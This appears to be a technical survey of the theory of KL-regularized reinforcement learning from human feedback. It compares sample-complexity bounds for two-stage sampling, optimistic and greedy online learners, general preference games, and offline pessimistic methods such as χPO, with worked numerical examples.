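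The quadratic bound also holds without the approximation. *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning from existing policies, bounds the KL divergence directly. If no reward is off by more than u, the gap is at most ηu²/2. A cruder argument gives a gap of at most 2u, because such an error changes the value of any policy by at most u. The quadratic bound is smaller when u is below 4/η, so with a weak penalty the learner needs a very accurate reward to benefit from it.

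With n labels, maximum likelihood reduces the mean squared error to order log N/n, where N is the number of candidate reward functions (or, for an infinite class, the number needed to approximate it). The gap is then of order η·log N/n, so getting it below ε takes about η·log N/ε labels. This assumes coverage, meaning that a small error on the labeled responses implies a small error on the responses that affect the gap.

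### An example with two responses

The example in the table has one prompt, two responses, a uniform π₀ and η = 1. The better response has a reward advantage of 1, so π* produces it 73.11% of the time. The table shows what happens if the learner overestimates the advantage.

| Estimated advantage | Frequency of the better response | Reward gained over π* | Extra KL penalty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
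| 1.1 | 75.03% | 0.01920 | 0.02015 | 0.00095 |
| 1.05 | 74.08% | 0.00972 | 0.00996 | 0.00024 |

The learned policy gets more reward than π*, but its extra KL penalty is slightly larger than its extra reward. Halving the error roughly halves both the extra reward and the extra penalty, but reduces the difference between them to a quarter.

By the earlier calculation from the slope of the sigmoid, estimating this reward difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 510 labels on pairs containing both responses, and the average gap is then about 0.00098. A standard error of 0.05 takes about 2,030 labels and gives an average gap of about 0.00025. With n labels the average gap is about 1/(2n), so halving it takes twice as many labels.

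Without the penalty, the learner has to commit to one response. If the reward advantage is 1, a few dozen useful labels are enough to be almost certain of the right choice. The average loss is largest when the advantage is about as small as the standard error. With 10,000 useful labels, the standard error for two nearly equal responses is 0.02. If the true advantage is 0.015, the learner picks the worse response 23% of the time, for an average loss of 0.0034. Four times as many labels only halve this worst-case loss, because the smallest advantage the learner can detect shrinks as 1/√n.

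At η = 1, the average regularized gap after the same 10,000 labels is about 0.00005. When the better response has an advantage of 0.015, π* produces it 50.4% of the time, and estimating the advantage with the wrong sign usually changes this by less than a percentage point. The penalty speeds up learning partly by making close choices unimportant, so the regularized learner has an easier task and is evaluated on a different objective.

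### Where earlier proofs lost the fast rate

Earlier analyses of the regularized objective started from an exact decomposition of the gap into three parts:

1. the average of r − r̂ under π*;
2. the average of r̂ − r under π_est;
3. the estimated objective of π* minus that of π_est, which cannot be positive because π_est maximizes the estimated objective.

They dropped the third part and bounded the first two by the average absolute error in the reward. That error shrinks as 1/√n, so their sample count was C²/ε², where C is the largest ratio of any policy's probability for a response to π₀'s.

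The worked example suggests that the faster rate is lost mainly when a proof bounds the first two parts separately. Zhao and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on logarithmic regret, instead attribute the loss to dropping the third part, which contains the KL terms. If the error of 0.1 lies entirely in the reward of the better response, the first part is −0.0731 and the second is 0.0750. Even without the third part, their sum is 0.0019, which is only twice the true gap of 0.00095 and still quadratic in the error. Bounding them separately gives 0.148, the sum of their absolute values. Proofs for optimistic algorithms lose the rate in a corresponding step, where they discard the first part because it is negative and keep the second, which is linear in the error.

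The 2024 proof by Zhao and colleagues keeps everything together. It treats the gap as a function of the estimated reward, computes the derivative and applies the mean value theorem. The result is

J(π*) − J(π_est) ≤ η · E_{a∼π_mid}[Δ²],

where π_mid is the optimal policy for some reward function between r and r̂. The bound is at least twice the true gap when errors are small, but it has the right order. Its drawback is that the squared error is an average over responses from π_mid. The learner does not know π_mid and has no samples from it.

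### Two-stage sampling

Zhao and colleagues solve this with two batches of labels. The version for preferences works as follows:

1. Draw m prompts, sample two responses to each from π₀, and label the pairs.
2. Fit a reward r̂₀ by maximum likelihood and form the policy π₁ ∝ π₀·exp(ηr̂₀).
3. Draw n more prompts, sample two responses to each from π₁, and label the pairs.
4. Fit a new reward r̂ to all m + n pairs and return the policy π_est ∝ π₀·exp(ηr̂).

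Both responses in a pair come from the same policy, whereas XPO always takes one of them from π₀. The reward model and the policy each need training only twice.

The guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient D². It is the smallest number such that, for any two reward functions R₁ and R₂ in the class and for every prompt x and response a that π₀ can produce,

[R₁(x,a) − R₂(x,a) − b(x)]² ≤ D² · E_{x′} Var_{a′∼π₀}[R₁(x′,a′) − R₂(x′,a′)]

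for some shift b(x) that depends only on the prompt and that comparisons cannot reveal. If two reward functions nearly agree on typical responses from π₀, a small D² forces them to nearly agree on all other responses too.

For one prompt with two responses, where π₀ produces one of them with probability p, D² equals 1/(4p(1 − p)). This is 1 if π₀ is uniform and about 250 if p is 0.001. When responses share features, D² can be much smaller than the number of responses would suggest. For a reward that is linear in d features, some choice of π₀ achieves a D² of order d. In RLHF, however, π₀ is the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, which was not chosen to make D² small.

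If rewards lie between 0 and B, the theorem requires

m of order η²D² · e^B · log N and n of order (η/ε) · e^B · log N

to bring the gap below order ε with high probability. For a fixed B, the total is of order max(η²D², η/ε)·log N. The factor e^B, which comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid, grows much more slowly with the reward range than the e^(4R_max) in XPO's bound, although XPO does without the coverage assumption.

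### Why the coverage term is added

Suppose first that all n labels come from π₀. The average squared error under π₀ is then about 1/n, and by the definition of D², the squared error on any response is at most D² times that average, or about D²/n. This includes the responses of π_mid, so the gap is at most about ηD²/n, and about ηD²/ε labels are enough to reduce it to ε. The coverage term D² multiplies 1/ε because every further reduction in the error depends on data that may seldom contain the relevant responses.

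In two-stage sampling, the first batch only has to bring the error on every response, up to the shift, below 1/η. With m labels the squared error is about D²/m, so this takes about η²D² labels, whatever the target ε. Then no factor exp(ηΔ) exceeds e, so every response is at least 1/e² (about 14%) as likely under π₁ as under π*. By the same argument, no response is more than e⁴ (about 55) times as likely under π_mid as under π₁. The bound on π_mid relies on r̂ being accurate to within 1/η everywhere, which is why the final fit includes the first batch.

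The second batch therefore comes from a policy close enough to π_mid that an average squared error of about 1/n on that batch implies a gap of at most about 55η/n, with no factor of D². A response that π* seldom produces will appear in few of the new pairs, but an error in its reward also has little effect on the gap.

The same reasoning explains why there is no exploration bonus. After the first batch, no response's estimated reward could be badly wrong. In the earlier example, π₀ produces the good response B once in a thousand times, with η = 10 and a true advantage of 1. Even if the first fit underestimates the advantage by 0.2, π₁ produces B 75% of the time. About 37% of its pairs then contain both responses, compared with 0.2% of the pairs from π₀.

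The next table uses the same example, with D² = 250 and η = 10. It sets all constants to 1 and omits log N and e^B.

| Target ε | One batch from π₀: ηD²/ε | Two-stage: η²D² + η/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25,000 | 25,100 |
| 0.01 | 250,000 | 26,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,500,000 | 35,000 |
| 0.0001 | 25,000,000 | 125,000 |

The second batch saves samples only when ε is below 1/η, which is 0.1 here. Between 0.1 and 1/(ηD²) = 0.0004, the first batch accounts for most of the samples and the total hardly depends on ε, so online data makes it possible to reach a smaller ε with almost no extra samples. The total grows as 1/ε only when ε is below 0.0004. The theorem's condition "for sufficiently small ε" can therefore require a gap far smaller than anyone would aim for, especially when coverage is poor.

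A better analysis would not let an offline learner match this. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove that any learner that only has data from π₀ needs at least order C*·η·log N/ε samples on some problems when ε is small. Here C* is an upper bound on the ratio π*(a|x)/π₀(a|x). Their theorem assumes numerical rewards and C* between 2 and e^(η/4). In these results, both protocols are near-linear in 1/ε, but the second batch removes the coverage factor from the term that grows with 1/ε.

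The additive form also depends on how one measures coverage. Zhao and colleagues give a second bound that replaces D² with the largest ratio π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) over policies within a certain KL distance of π₀. The sample count is then this ratio times η/ε, so coverage again multiplies the count even though the learner collects two batches. They leave open whether a better proof could make the coverage term additive.

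The experiment is small and uses synthetic data. It has five possible responses, prompts are random points on a sphere in ten dimensions, and π₀ is uniform. Averaged over ten runs, two-stage sampling with equal batches reaches a clearly smaller gap than sampling only from π₀ with the same number of labels. A uniform policy over five responses covers all of them well, so the experiment does not test the case in which finding rare responses in the first batch takes many labels.

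The constants in the proof are also too large to use for planning how many samples to collect. For numerical rewards between 0 and 1, the proof's bound on the gap is roughly 2,300·η·log(2N/δ)/n, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The direct calculation for two responses at η = 1 gave 1/(2n).

### The matching lower bound

Any algorithm needs at least order η·log N/ε samples when ε is small, even if it chooses which responses to label. Zhao and colleagues show this with M equally likely prompts and two responses to each. For each prompt, one response has a reward c higher than the other, but which one is unknown. There are 2^M possible reward functions, so log N is proportional to M, and labels for one prompt give no information about the others.

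Learning which response is better takes about 1/c² labels per prompt. Until then, the best policy is to produce both equally often. A formula from Liu's lower bound gives the resulting loss under a uniform π₀:

(1/η) · log cosh(ηc/2).

This is about ηc²/8 when c is well below 1/η, and about c/2 when c is well above it. The two cases produce the two rates:

- If ε is small compared with 1/η, a loss of ε corresponds to c of order √(ε/η). Detecting that advantage takes about η/ε labels per prompt.
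- If ε is large compared with 1/η, a loss of ε corresponds to c of order ε. Detecting it takes about 1/ε² labels per prompt.

Multiplying by the number of prompts gives a lower bound of order min(η·log N/ε, log N/ε²). Zhao and colleagues treat the two cases separately, splitting them at ε = 1/(64η). They prove the bound for both numerical rewards and preferences when η > 4 and ε < 1/256.

Liu simulated a multi-step version of the same choice, where each sample is an observed transition rather than a comparison. In the hardest case, the loss fell first as 1/√n and then as 1/n, and the switch came at smaller sample sizes when the penalty was stronger. Between 100 and 30,000,000 samples, the loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted curve. Both rates therefore appear at ordinary sample sizes in this problem, which is simple enough to analyze exactly.

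For RLHF with a bounded reward, the upper and lower bounds are both of order η·log N/ε when ε is below about 1/(ηD²). For larger ε, the upper bound is η²D²·log N, but the lower bound does not show that this many labels are necessary. Ji and colleagues therefore list two-stage sampling among the algorithms without a tight lower bound.

### What the proof assumes

The identity for the gap needs no assumptions about learning, but the sample complexity bound needs several:

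- Realizability: if the best available reward function has an error with variance v across the responses of π*, the gap stays near ηv/2 however many labels the learner collects.
- A bounded reward: the factor e^B is about 22,000 at B = 10. Developers can clip the output of a reward model to enforce a limit. Zhao and colleagues point out that DPO offers no such control over its implied reward, so their theorem does not cover it.
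- A fixed η: the penalty has to keep its strength as ε shrinks, because a learner that raises η in proportion to 1/ε is back at 1/ε² labels.
- Exact optimization: the learner finds the global maximum of the likelihood and can sample exactly from π₀·exp(ηr̂). Rejection sampling approximates the second step. By the identity, a policy that ends training at a KL divergence of 0.01 from π* has a gap of 0.01/η even if its reward estimate is perfect.
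- Global coverage: D² has to be finite and, for the bound to be useful, moderate. It covers every prompt and every response that π₀ can produce, including responses that neither π* nor the learned policy would use much.

The coverage assumption is the most restrictive of these. In the two-response problem on which online DPO gets stuck, π₀ produces the good response with probability e^(−η/8). At η = 100, D² is about 67,000, so the first batch needs η²D², or about 670 million, labels. This is still the exponential delay that XPO's bonus avoids. In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues themselves call the assumption "relatively strong" and remove it by returning to optimism.

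## Logarithmic regret with optimism and with greedy sampling

In two-stage sampling, the first batch must be large enough to estimate the reward of every response that π₀ can produce. A learner that explores does not need this batch, because it chooses where to collect data as it goes. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao and colleagues combine an exploration bonus with the curvature of the regularized objective and prove a regret bound that grows with log T instead of √T. They assume that the learner observes a noisy numerical reward for each response, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, so T counts scored responses, not comparisons.

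### Optimism and squared errors

Their algorithm, KL-UCB, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, sample one response from the current policy π_t and observe its reward.
2. Fit a reward function r̂ to all the rewards so far by least squares.
3. Compute a bonus b(x,a), which is large for responses on which the reward functions that still fit the data disagree.
4. Use π₀·exp(η(r̂ + b)), rescaled to sum to one, as the next policy.

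The bonus is large enough that, with high probability, r̂ + b is at least the true reward for every response.

The proof starts from the same kind of inequality as two-stage sampling. The gap is at most η times the average of Δ² under a policy π_mid that lies between π* and π_t, where Δ is now the error of the optimistic reward r̂ + b. The difficulty was that the learner has no samples from π_mid. With optimism, Δ is never negative. Moving from π* towards π_t then shifts probability to the responses with the largest overestimates, so the average of Δ² rises along the way and is highest at π_t itself. Therefore

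J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ η · E_{a∼π_t}[Δ²] ≤ 4η · E_{a∼π_t}[b²].

The learner samples from π_t, so if it overestimates a response, it soon collects the data that correct the mistake. Without the bonus, some errors could be negative. An underestimated response has less probability under π_t than under π*, so the learner might hardly ever sample it.

Earlier proofs for optimistic algorithms sum the bonuses, which shrink roughly as 1/√t, so the total grows as √T. The sum of the squared bonuses grows only as log T, because each shrinks as 1/t.

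### The eluder dimension

The regret of KL-UCB is at most of order

η · d · log(NT/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed probability of failure and d is the eluder dimension of the class. To define d, take a sequence of responses and ask how surprising each one could be given those before it. The surprise U of a response is the largest possible value of

|r₁(x,a) − r₂(x,a)| / √(λ + sum of (r₁ − r₂)² over the earlier responses),

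where r₁ and r₂ are any two candidate reward functions and λ is a small constant. U is large if two functions that nearly agree on all the earlier responses disagree on the new one. The eluder dimension is the largest total of U², with each term capped at 1, over any sequence of T responses.

Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of ten features and that each response has exactly one of them. With λ = 1, a response whose feature has already appeared n times has U² = 1/(n + 1). The sum of U² is largest when the features appear equally often, reaching about 75 after 10,000 responses and 121 after a million. After a given number of responses, this maximum depends on the number of features, not on how many of the responses are different. In general, a linear class with m features has an eluder dimension of order m·log T. Its log N is also of order m, up to a logarithm, so the regret is of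 order η·m²·log²T. Such bounds are often called logarithmic even though the logarithm is squared.

The regret bound implies a sample complexity of about η·d·log N/ε, whereas two-stage sampling needs (η²D² + η/ε)·log N samples. Optimism removes the coverage term D² but multiplies the 1/ε term by d, so its bound is better than that of two-stage sampling when π₀ covers the good responses poorly and worse when π₀ covers them well.

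Zhao and colleagues also extend the result to tasks with H steps. They replace π* by the learned policy one step at a time and bound the loss from each replacement as above. This adds a factor of H² to the regret and requires the further assumption that applying one step of look-ahead to a function in the value class gives another function in the class.

The main practical obstacle is computing the bonus, which requires finding, among all reward functions that fit the data, the two that differ most on a response. A formula gives the bonus when rewards are linear, but this search is infeasible for a large neural network.

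### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues leave out the bonus and learn from comparisons. In each round, their learner receives a preference label on two responses, one from the current policy and one from π₀. It then refits the reward to all labels so far and switches to the optimal policy for the new reward.

The proof again has to control the error under π_mid, but it does so by limiting how much any two policies can differ. With rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate policy gives each response a probability within a factor e^η of π₀'s, so any two candidates are within a factor e^(2η) of each other. Hence

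J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ η · e^(2η) · E_{a∼π_t, ã∼π₀}[(error in the reward difference between a and ã)²].

No response can run out of data entirely, because the learner samples it at least e^(−2η) times as often as π_mid does.

In the earlier example with responses A and B at η = 10, a few wrong labels may make the learner rank B below A, but π₀ still samples B in one round out of a thousand. Once the learner ranks B above A and its policy approaches π*, 96% of the pairs contain both responses.

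The theorem for the Bradley–Terry model gives the exponential factor as e^η, but the proof in the appendix arrives at a larger one:

Regret(T) ≤ 4η · e^(2η+1) · d · log(NT/δ).

The next table compares the factors that depend on η. Its last column anticipates the result for general preferences, discussed below.

| η | Optimism: η | Largest ratio to π₀: e^η | Greedy, Bradley–Terry: e^(2η) | Greedy, general preferences: e^(9η) |
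|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 5 | 148 | 22,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 | 10 | 22,000 | 490 million | 1.2 × 10³⁹ |

At η = 1, leaving out the bonus makes little difference. But language models seem to move much further from π₀ than they would at η = 1. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues) cites training runs in which the average ratio π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) exceeded e^25. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ratios of that size require η above 25, which makes e^(2η) more than 10²¹.

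*When Greedy Sampling Explores* removes the explicit dependence on the eluder dimension d. A short calculation shows why. After t rounds, the average squared error over the policies sampled so far is about (log N)/t. The next policy and π_mid are both within a factor of e^(2η) of those policies, so the gap is at most about η·e^(2η)·(log N)/t. Summing over the rounds gives η·e^(2η)·log N·log T, which has no factor of d. The paper also finds that greedy sampling has a better guarantee than added exploration under a strong penalty, but a worse one as the penalty weakens.

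The same reasoning applies to a learner that draws both responses from π₀ and never samples from its own policy. The error under π_mid is then at most e^η times the error under π₀, which is a smaller factor than e^(2η). The proof therefore gives no reason to expect greedy online sampling to need fewer labels than a fixed dataset from π₀, even though the online pairs become far more informative in the example with A and B.

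### The price of not exploring

The exponential factor arises because greedy sampling does not explore, and it explains why the result for greedy sampling is consistent with the lower bound for online DPO. Without an exploration bonus, a learner may waste a number of rounds that is exponential in η but does not depend on ε.

The fast rate saves labels only if ε is small enough to offset the factor multiplying 1/ε. Ignoring d and log N, greedy sampling needs about η·e^(2η)/ε labels, which is fewer than 1/ε² only if ε is below 0.14 at η = 1, 9 × 10⁻⁶ at η = 5 and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at η = 10. For optimism, ε only has to be below 1/η.

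Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The problem on which online DPO gets stuck shows that some exponential factor is necessary, at least if the learner breaks ties badly. Suppose greedy sampling has two candidate reward functions, the true one and a constant, which corresponds to π₀. If ties go to the constant, the learner can get stuck at π₀ in the same way, at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½·e^(η/8) rounds. The regret by then is at least e^(η/8)/16, while log T is only about η/8, so no bound polynomial in both η and log T can hold for greedy sampling. The true exponent could lie anywhere between η/8 and 2η.

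The simulations by Wu and colleagues do not reach the regime where this matters. They use six possible responses, five-dimensional features and η = 1, and average over five runs. Greedy sampling accumulates slightly more regret than optimism, but regret grows at about the same rate under both. Greedy sampling also converges in further runs at η = 2 and η = 3.

### Preferences that no single reward explains

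The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle of preferences, because no assignment of rewards fits one. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

A general preference model drops the reward and learns the probability P(a¹ beats a²) for each pair directly. There is then no best response to aim for, so Ye and colleagues define the target through a game between two policies:

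J(π¹, π²) = P(π¹ beats π²) − (1/η) · KL(π¹‖π₀) + (1/η) · KL(π²‖π₀).

The first player maximizes J and the second minimizes it. At the Nash equilibrium, neither can gain by changing policy. Because the game is symmetric, both players use the same policy π* at equilibrium, and the value of the game is 1/2. The gap of a learned policy is 1/2 minus its value against the opponent that does best against it. In the cycle with a uniform π₀, the equilibrium policy is uniform and wins half the time against any opponent. A policy that always answers A wins a third of the time against one that always answers C.

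The objective also changes when a reward exists, because the probability of winning levels off at large reward differences. Ye and colleagues note that replacing this probability with the log-odds would recover the reward objective. A gap of 0.01 in this game is therefore not the same quantity as a gap of 0.01 in regularized reward.

Some evidence also suggests that direct preference models are more accurate than reward models. In one comparison, one of each was trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same data. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of how well models identify the better of two answers, the preference model was right 94.8% of the time and the reward model 87.8%. On ordinary chat, the reward model was slightly ahead, at 99.4% to 98.9%. The preference model's advantage in reasoning does not prove that preferences are cyclic, since errors may simply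 be easier to detect when a model processes both answers together.

Their online algorithm uses two policies. The main policy is the equilibrium for the current estimate of P. The second, which they call the enhancer, generates the responses whose comparison with the main policy's responses is most uncertain. The number of batches is about twice the eluder dimension and depends on ε only through logarithms, but the number of labels in each batch is proportional to 1/ε².

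Wu and colleagues reduce this to a near-linear rate with greedy sampling. The equilibrium has nearly the same form as the optimal policy for a reward,

π*(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) · exp(η · P(a beats π*)),

except that π* appears on both sides, so they compute it by applying the formula repeatedly. Winning probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and each candidate policy is again within a factor e^η of π₀. The theorem once more gives the exponential factor as e^η, while the proof gives

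Regret(T) ≤ 4η · e^(3η) · (4η² · e^(6η) + 1) · d · log(NT/δ).

The exponent is larger because an error in the estimate of P also changes which opponent is strongest, and bounding that change takes several more comparisons with π₀. At η = 1, the factor multiplying d·log(NT/δ) is about 130,000, compared with 80 for the Bradley–Terry model.

### Fast rates for other penalties

The results so far use the exponential formula for the optimal policy, which is specific to the KL penalty. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) obtains fast rates for any strongly convex penalty, one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Examples include the χ²-divergence and Tsallis entropy.

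They assume a particular preference model. Each response has a vector φ of d features (d is the number of features from here on), and

P(a¹ beats a²) = μ(φ₁ᵀ Θ φ₂),

where μ is a function such as the sigmoid. The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses reverses the sign. This model can represent cycles. Place A, B and C on a circle at 0°, 120° and 240°, and let φ₁ᵀΘφ₂ be 0.8 times the sine of the angle from the first response to the second. With the sigmoid, each response beats the next one around the circle two times out of three.

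Their proof that the gap X is quadratic in the estimation error e takes three steps:

1. The gap is at most the error in the predicted winning probability of the learned policy against its most dangerous opponent.
2. Against a copy of itself, the learned policy wins half the time under any skew-symmetric matrix, so the prediction is exact. The error against another opponent is therefore at most of order D·e, where D is the distance between that opponent and the learned policy, plus a term of order e².
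3. Strong convexity makes distant opponents expensive, so D is at most of order √(ηX).

Apart from the e² term, combining the steps gives X ≤ c·e·√(ηX) for some constant c. Dividing by √X and squaring gives X ≤ c²·η·e².

To turn this into a regret bound, Lee and colleagues assume feature coverage. The learner must have an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space, with an average squared component of at least C_min. The second response in each pair comes from this policy instead of π₀. The regret of greedy sampling is then at most of order

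min{ η·d⁴·log²T / C_min, d²·√T·log T / √C_min }.

The bound replaces the exponential factor in η with 1/C_min, which is at least d and does not depend on the penalty. As the penalty weakens, the bound switches to √T instead of becoming infinite. Lee and colleagues show that no choice of η, even one that varies with T, turns Wu and colleagues' bound into a guarantee of order T^(1−γ) for any γ > 0 in the unpenalized game.

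Because of the powers of d, the log²T bound becomes the smaller of the two only after many rounds. With ten features, the best possible C_min and all other constants set to 1, this takes about 21 million rounds at η = 1 and about 4 billion at η = 10.

Some of this dependence on d comes from the method of proof. With 100 features, a rank-2 Θ has about 200 free parameters, but the eluder dimension of the class is of order d²/2, or about 5,000. The eluder dimension allows for an adversary who presents pairs that each reveal a single entry of the matrix, so low rank does not reduce it.

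A second algorithm does exploit the rank. It collects n comparisons with the exploration policy, fits a low-rank matrix and keeps the resulting policy for all remaining rounds. The analysis implies that this policy has a gap of order η·r·log d/(C_min⁴·n), where 2r is the largest rank allowed, so the sample complexity is near-linear in 1/ε. The algorithm's regret grows as √T, which would normally convert to 1/ε² labels, but the learner uses only the n labels from the first stage. This learner is offline because it collects those labels before any training.

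## How many samples a fixed preference dataset needs

The low-rank method of Lee and colleagues trains only after it has all its labels, but it still chooses the policy that generates the responses. A learner using a public preference dataset cannot choose how the responses are generated. Some responses appear in thousands of comparisons and others in one or none, and the learner gets no later labels to correct its mistakes. The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward of responses with little data, the reverse of an exploration bonus.

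### Where maximum likelihood fails

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, showed that RLHF can need this remedy. They study learning from preferences, assume the reward is linear in known features, and measure error in plain reward. Their counterexample has one prompt and four responses, and the true weights of the two relevant features are −1 and 0.1.

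| Response | Features | Reward | Comparisons in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 with B |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with A, one with C |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | one with B |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

D is the best response, although it never appears in the data. The comparisons between A and B determine the second weight. Only the single comparison between B and C gives information about the first weight, and B wins it 27% of the time. When B wins, maximum likelihood usually makes the first weight positive, so the learner picks A or B and loses at least 1. Further comparisons between A and B don't help, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n.

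A pessimistic learner lowers each response's estimated reward, and lowers it more when the data cover that response's features poorly. The rewards of A and B depend on the first weight, which one label leaves almost unknown, so their adjusted rewards are low. D's lead over C depends only on the second weight. The learner therefore chooses D, or at worst C, and its loss shrinks as 1/√n.

In general, pessimism needs about dΛ²/ε² labels, times a factor for the flat ends of the sigmoid. Here d is the number of features and Λ measures how poorly the data cover the features of the best policy. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order in d, Λ and ε. The counterexample is extreme because the first weight gets exactly one label, however large the dataset. If the comparisons between B and C grew in proportion to n, maximum likelihood would find D too. Pessimism protects against uneven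 data without improving the rate on even data.

### Covering every policy or only the target

The policies that a dataset has to cover determine how uneven it can be. In the next example, π₀ generates both responses in each pair. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is again the average of π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) over responses from π, so a policy that always gives the same response has a coefficient of one divided by that response's frequency under π₀.

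| Response | Reward | Frequency under π₀ | Pairs containing it, out of 1,000 | Coefficient of always giving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 840 | 1.7 |
| B | 1 | 39.9% | 639 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.1% | 2 | 1,000 |

Single-policy coverage is the coefficient of the target policy alone. If the target policy always answers B, this coefficient is 2.5. All-policy coverage is the largest coefficient of any policy the learner might return, which is 1,000 here.

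C can mislead a learner without pessimism. With 1,000 pairs, there is about a 17% chance that C appears at least once and wins every time. Maximum likelihood then gives C the highest reward that the class allows. Since any rarely sampled response could look best by chance, guarantees for learners without pessimism usually depend on all-policy coverage.

Pessimism removes this dependence by a short argument. Write Ĵ for the value computed from the lowered rewards and π̂ for the policy that maximizes it. If the lowered rewards never exceed the true ones, then J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*), and so

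J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*).

The right side is how much the learner underestimates the target. It is small when the data cover the target well, even if they contain little information about C.

### Over-optimization in DPO

Training against a learned reward often raises that reward while the true quality of the answers falls, which is called over-optimization. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the KL penalty for moving away from π₀ already acts as a kind of pessimism. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimization.

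Their example has n labelled pairs, four responses and two candidate reward functions. The table below shows the results for n = 1,000 and η = 20. There is a 13.5% chance that neither of the two rare responses appears in the data. Both candidates then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. The last two columns show what DPO and χ²-preference optimization (χPO), the alternative from Huang and colleagues, do with the same wrong reward.

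| Response | True reward | Learned reward | π₀ | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 4.3% | 99.5% |
| Rare and good | 1 | 0 | 0.05% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 1 | 0.05% | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| Common and bad | 0 | 0 | 49.9% | about 0 | 0.03% |

No learner could identify the good rare response from these data, but they cover the safe one well. Compared with always giving the safe response, DPO loses 0.48 in plain reward and χPO loses 0.003. DPO also lowers the probability of every response in the dataset, preferred or not, an effect several groups have reported in practice.

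In this example a stronger penalty can reduce DPO's loss, which is smallest, at 0.03, when η is about 7. χPO loses 0.06 there, but it can safely use a weaker penalty. At η = 20 it loses 0.003, about a tenth of DPO's smallest loss. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which DPO does badly at every penalty strength, because a penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimization keeps the policy too close to π₀.

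### The χ² penalty

χPO changes one part of the DPO loss. Where DPO has the logarithm of the ratio z = π(a|x)/π₀(a|x), χPO has

φ(z) = z + log z,

and it clips the resulting reward difference to between −2R_max and 2R_max. The change corresponds to adding a χ²-divergence to the KL penalty. For large z, the term z dominates, so the policy has to pay much more for making a rare response common. The optimal policy under the KL penalty can raise the probability of a response by a factor of e^(ηR_max). With the added χ² term, the limit is of order 1 + ηR_max. At η = 20 and R_max = 1, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

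The χ²-divergence suits this purpose because it measures how much errors can grow as the policy moves away from the data. If the learned reward has mean squared error e² on pairs from π₀, its average error on responses from π is at most of order e·√C(π), where C(π) is the coverage coefficient. C(π) equals the χ²-divergence of π from π₀, up to a constant shift and scale. Penalizing this divergence therefore discourages policies whose estimated reward is least reliable, without requiring the learner to compute a confidence interval.

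Huang and colleagues prove that χPO competes with any policy π* using about

V_max² · e^(4R_max) · C(π*) · log|Π| / ε²

preference labels, where V_max bounds the reward differences that the policies in the class Π imply. The error is in plain reward. Since π₀ has a coefficient of 1, the bound also ensures that training does not leave the model much worse than it began. Choosing the best penalty strength requires knowing C(π*), and without that knowledge the bound has C(π*)² instead.

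XPO's online bound has nearly the same form, but it uses coverability in place of C(π*) and measures error in regularized reward. In the earlier example, where π₀ gives the good response one time in a thousand, C(π*) is about 915 at η = 10 and coverability is 1.96. By these two bounds, the advantage of collecting data online comes from coverage, since both bounds depend on ε in the same way.

A more direct offline counterpart to XPO reverses the sign of the bonus, so training raises the probability of responses from π₀ instead of lowering it. This amounts to DPO with some supervised fine-tuning mixed in. Huang and colleagues show that this method can still over-optimize unless the policy class is convex, a condition that language models don't satisfy and XPO doesn't need.

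### When the source of the data is unknown

χPO's guarantee assumes that π₀ generated the dataset. Public datasets often violate this. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available to whoever trains on the data. The ratio π/π₀ then no longer shows which responses the dataset covers.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measure uncertainty by disagreement between models instead. Their method, PEPO, works as follows:

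1. Split the dataset into L equal parts.
2. Train a separate policy on each part with a version of the DPO loss that infers slightly smaller reward differences from the same labels.
3. Put the policies' probabilities on a common scale, and score each response by the lowest value that any of them gives it.
4. Sample responses in proportion to these scores.

A response gets a high score only if all L policies give it a high value. Step 4 can use rejection sampling, which draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with probability equal to its score divided by that policy's value for it. Sampling takes longer when the policies disagree.

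For S prompts and A possible responses to each, Barla and colleagues bound the gap in regularized reward after n preference labels by the smaller of

√(C(π*) · e^(R_max) · S · A² / n) and η · C · e^(R_max) · S · A² / n,

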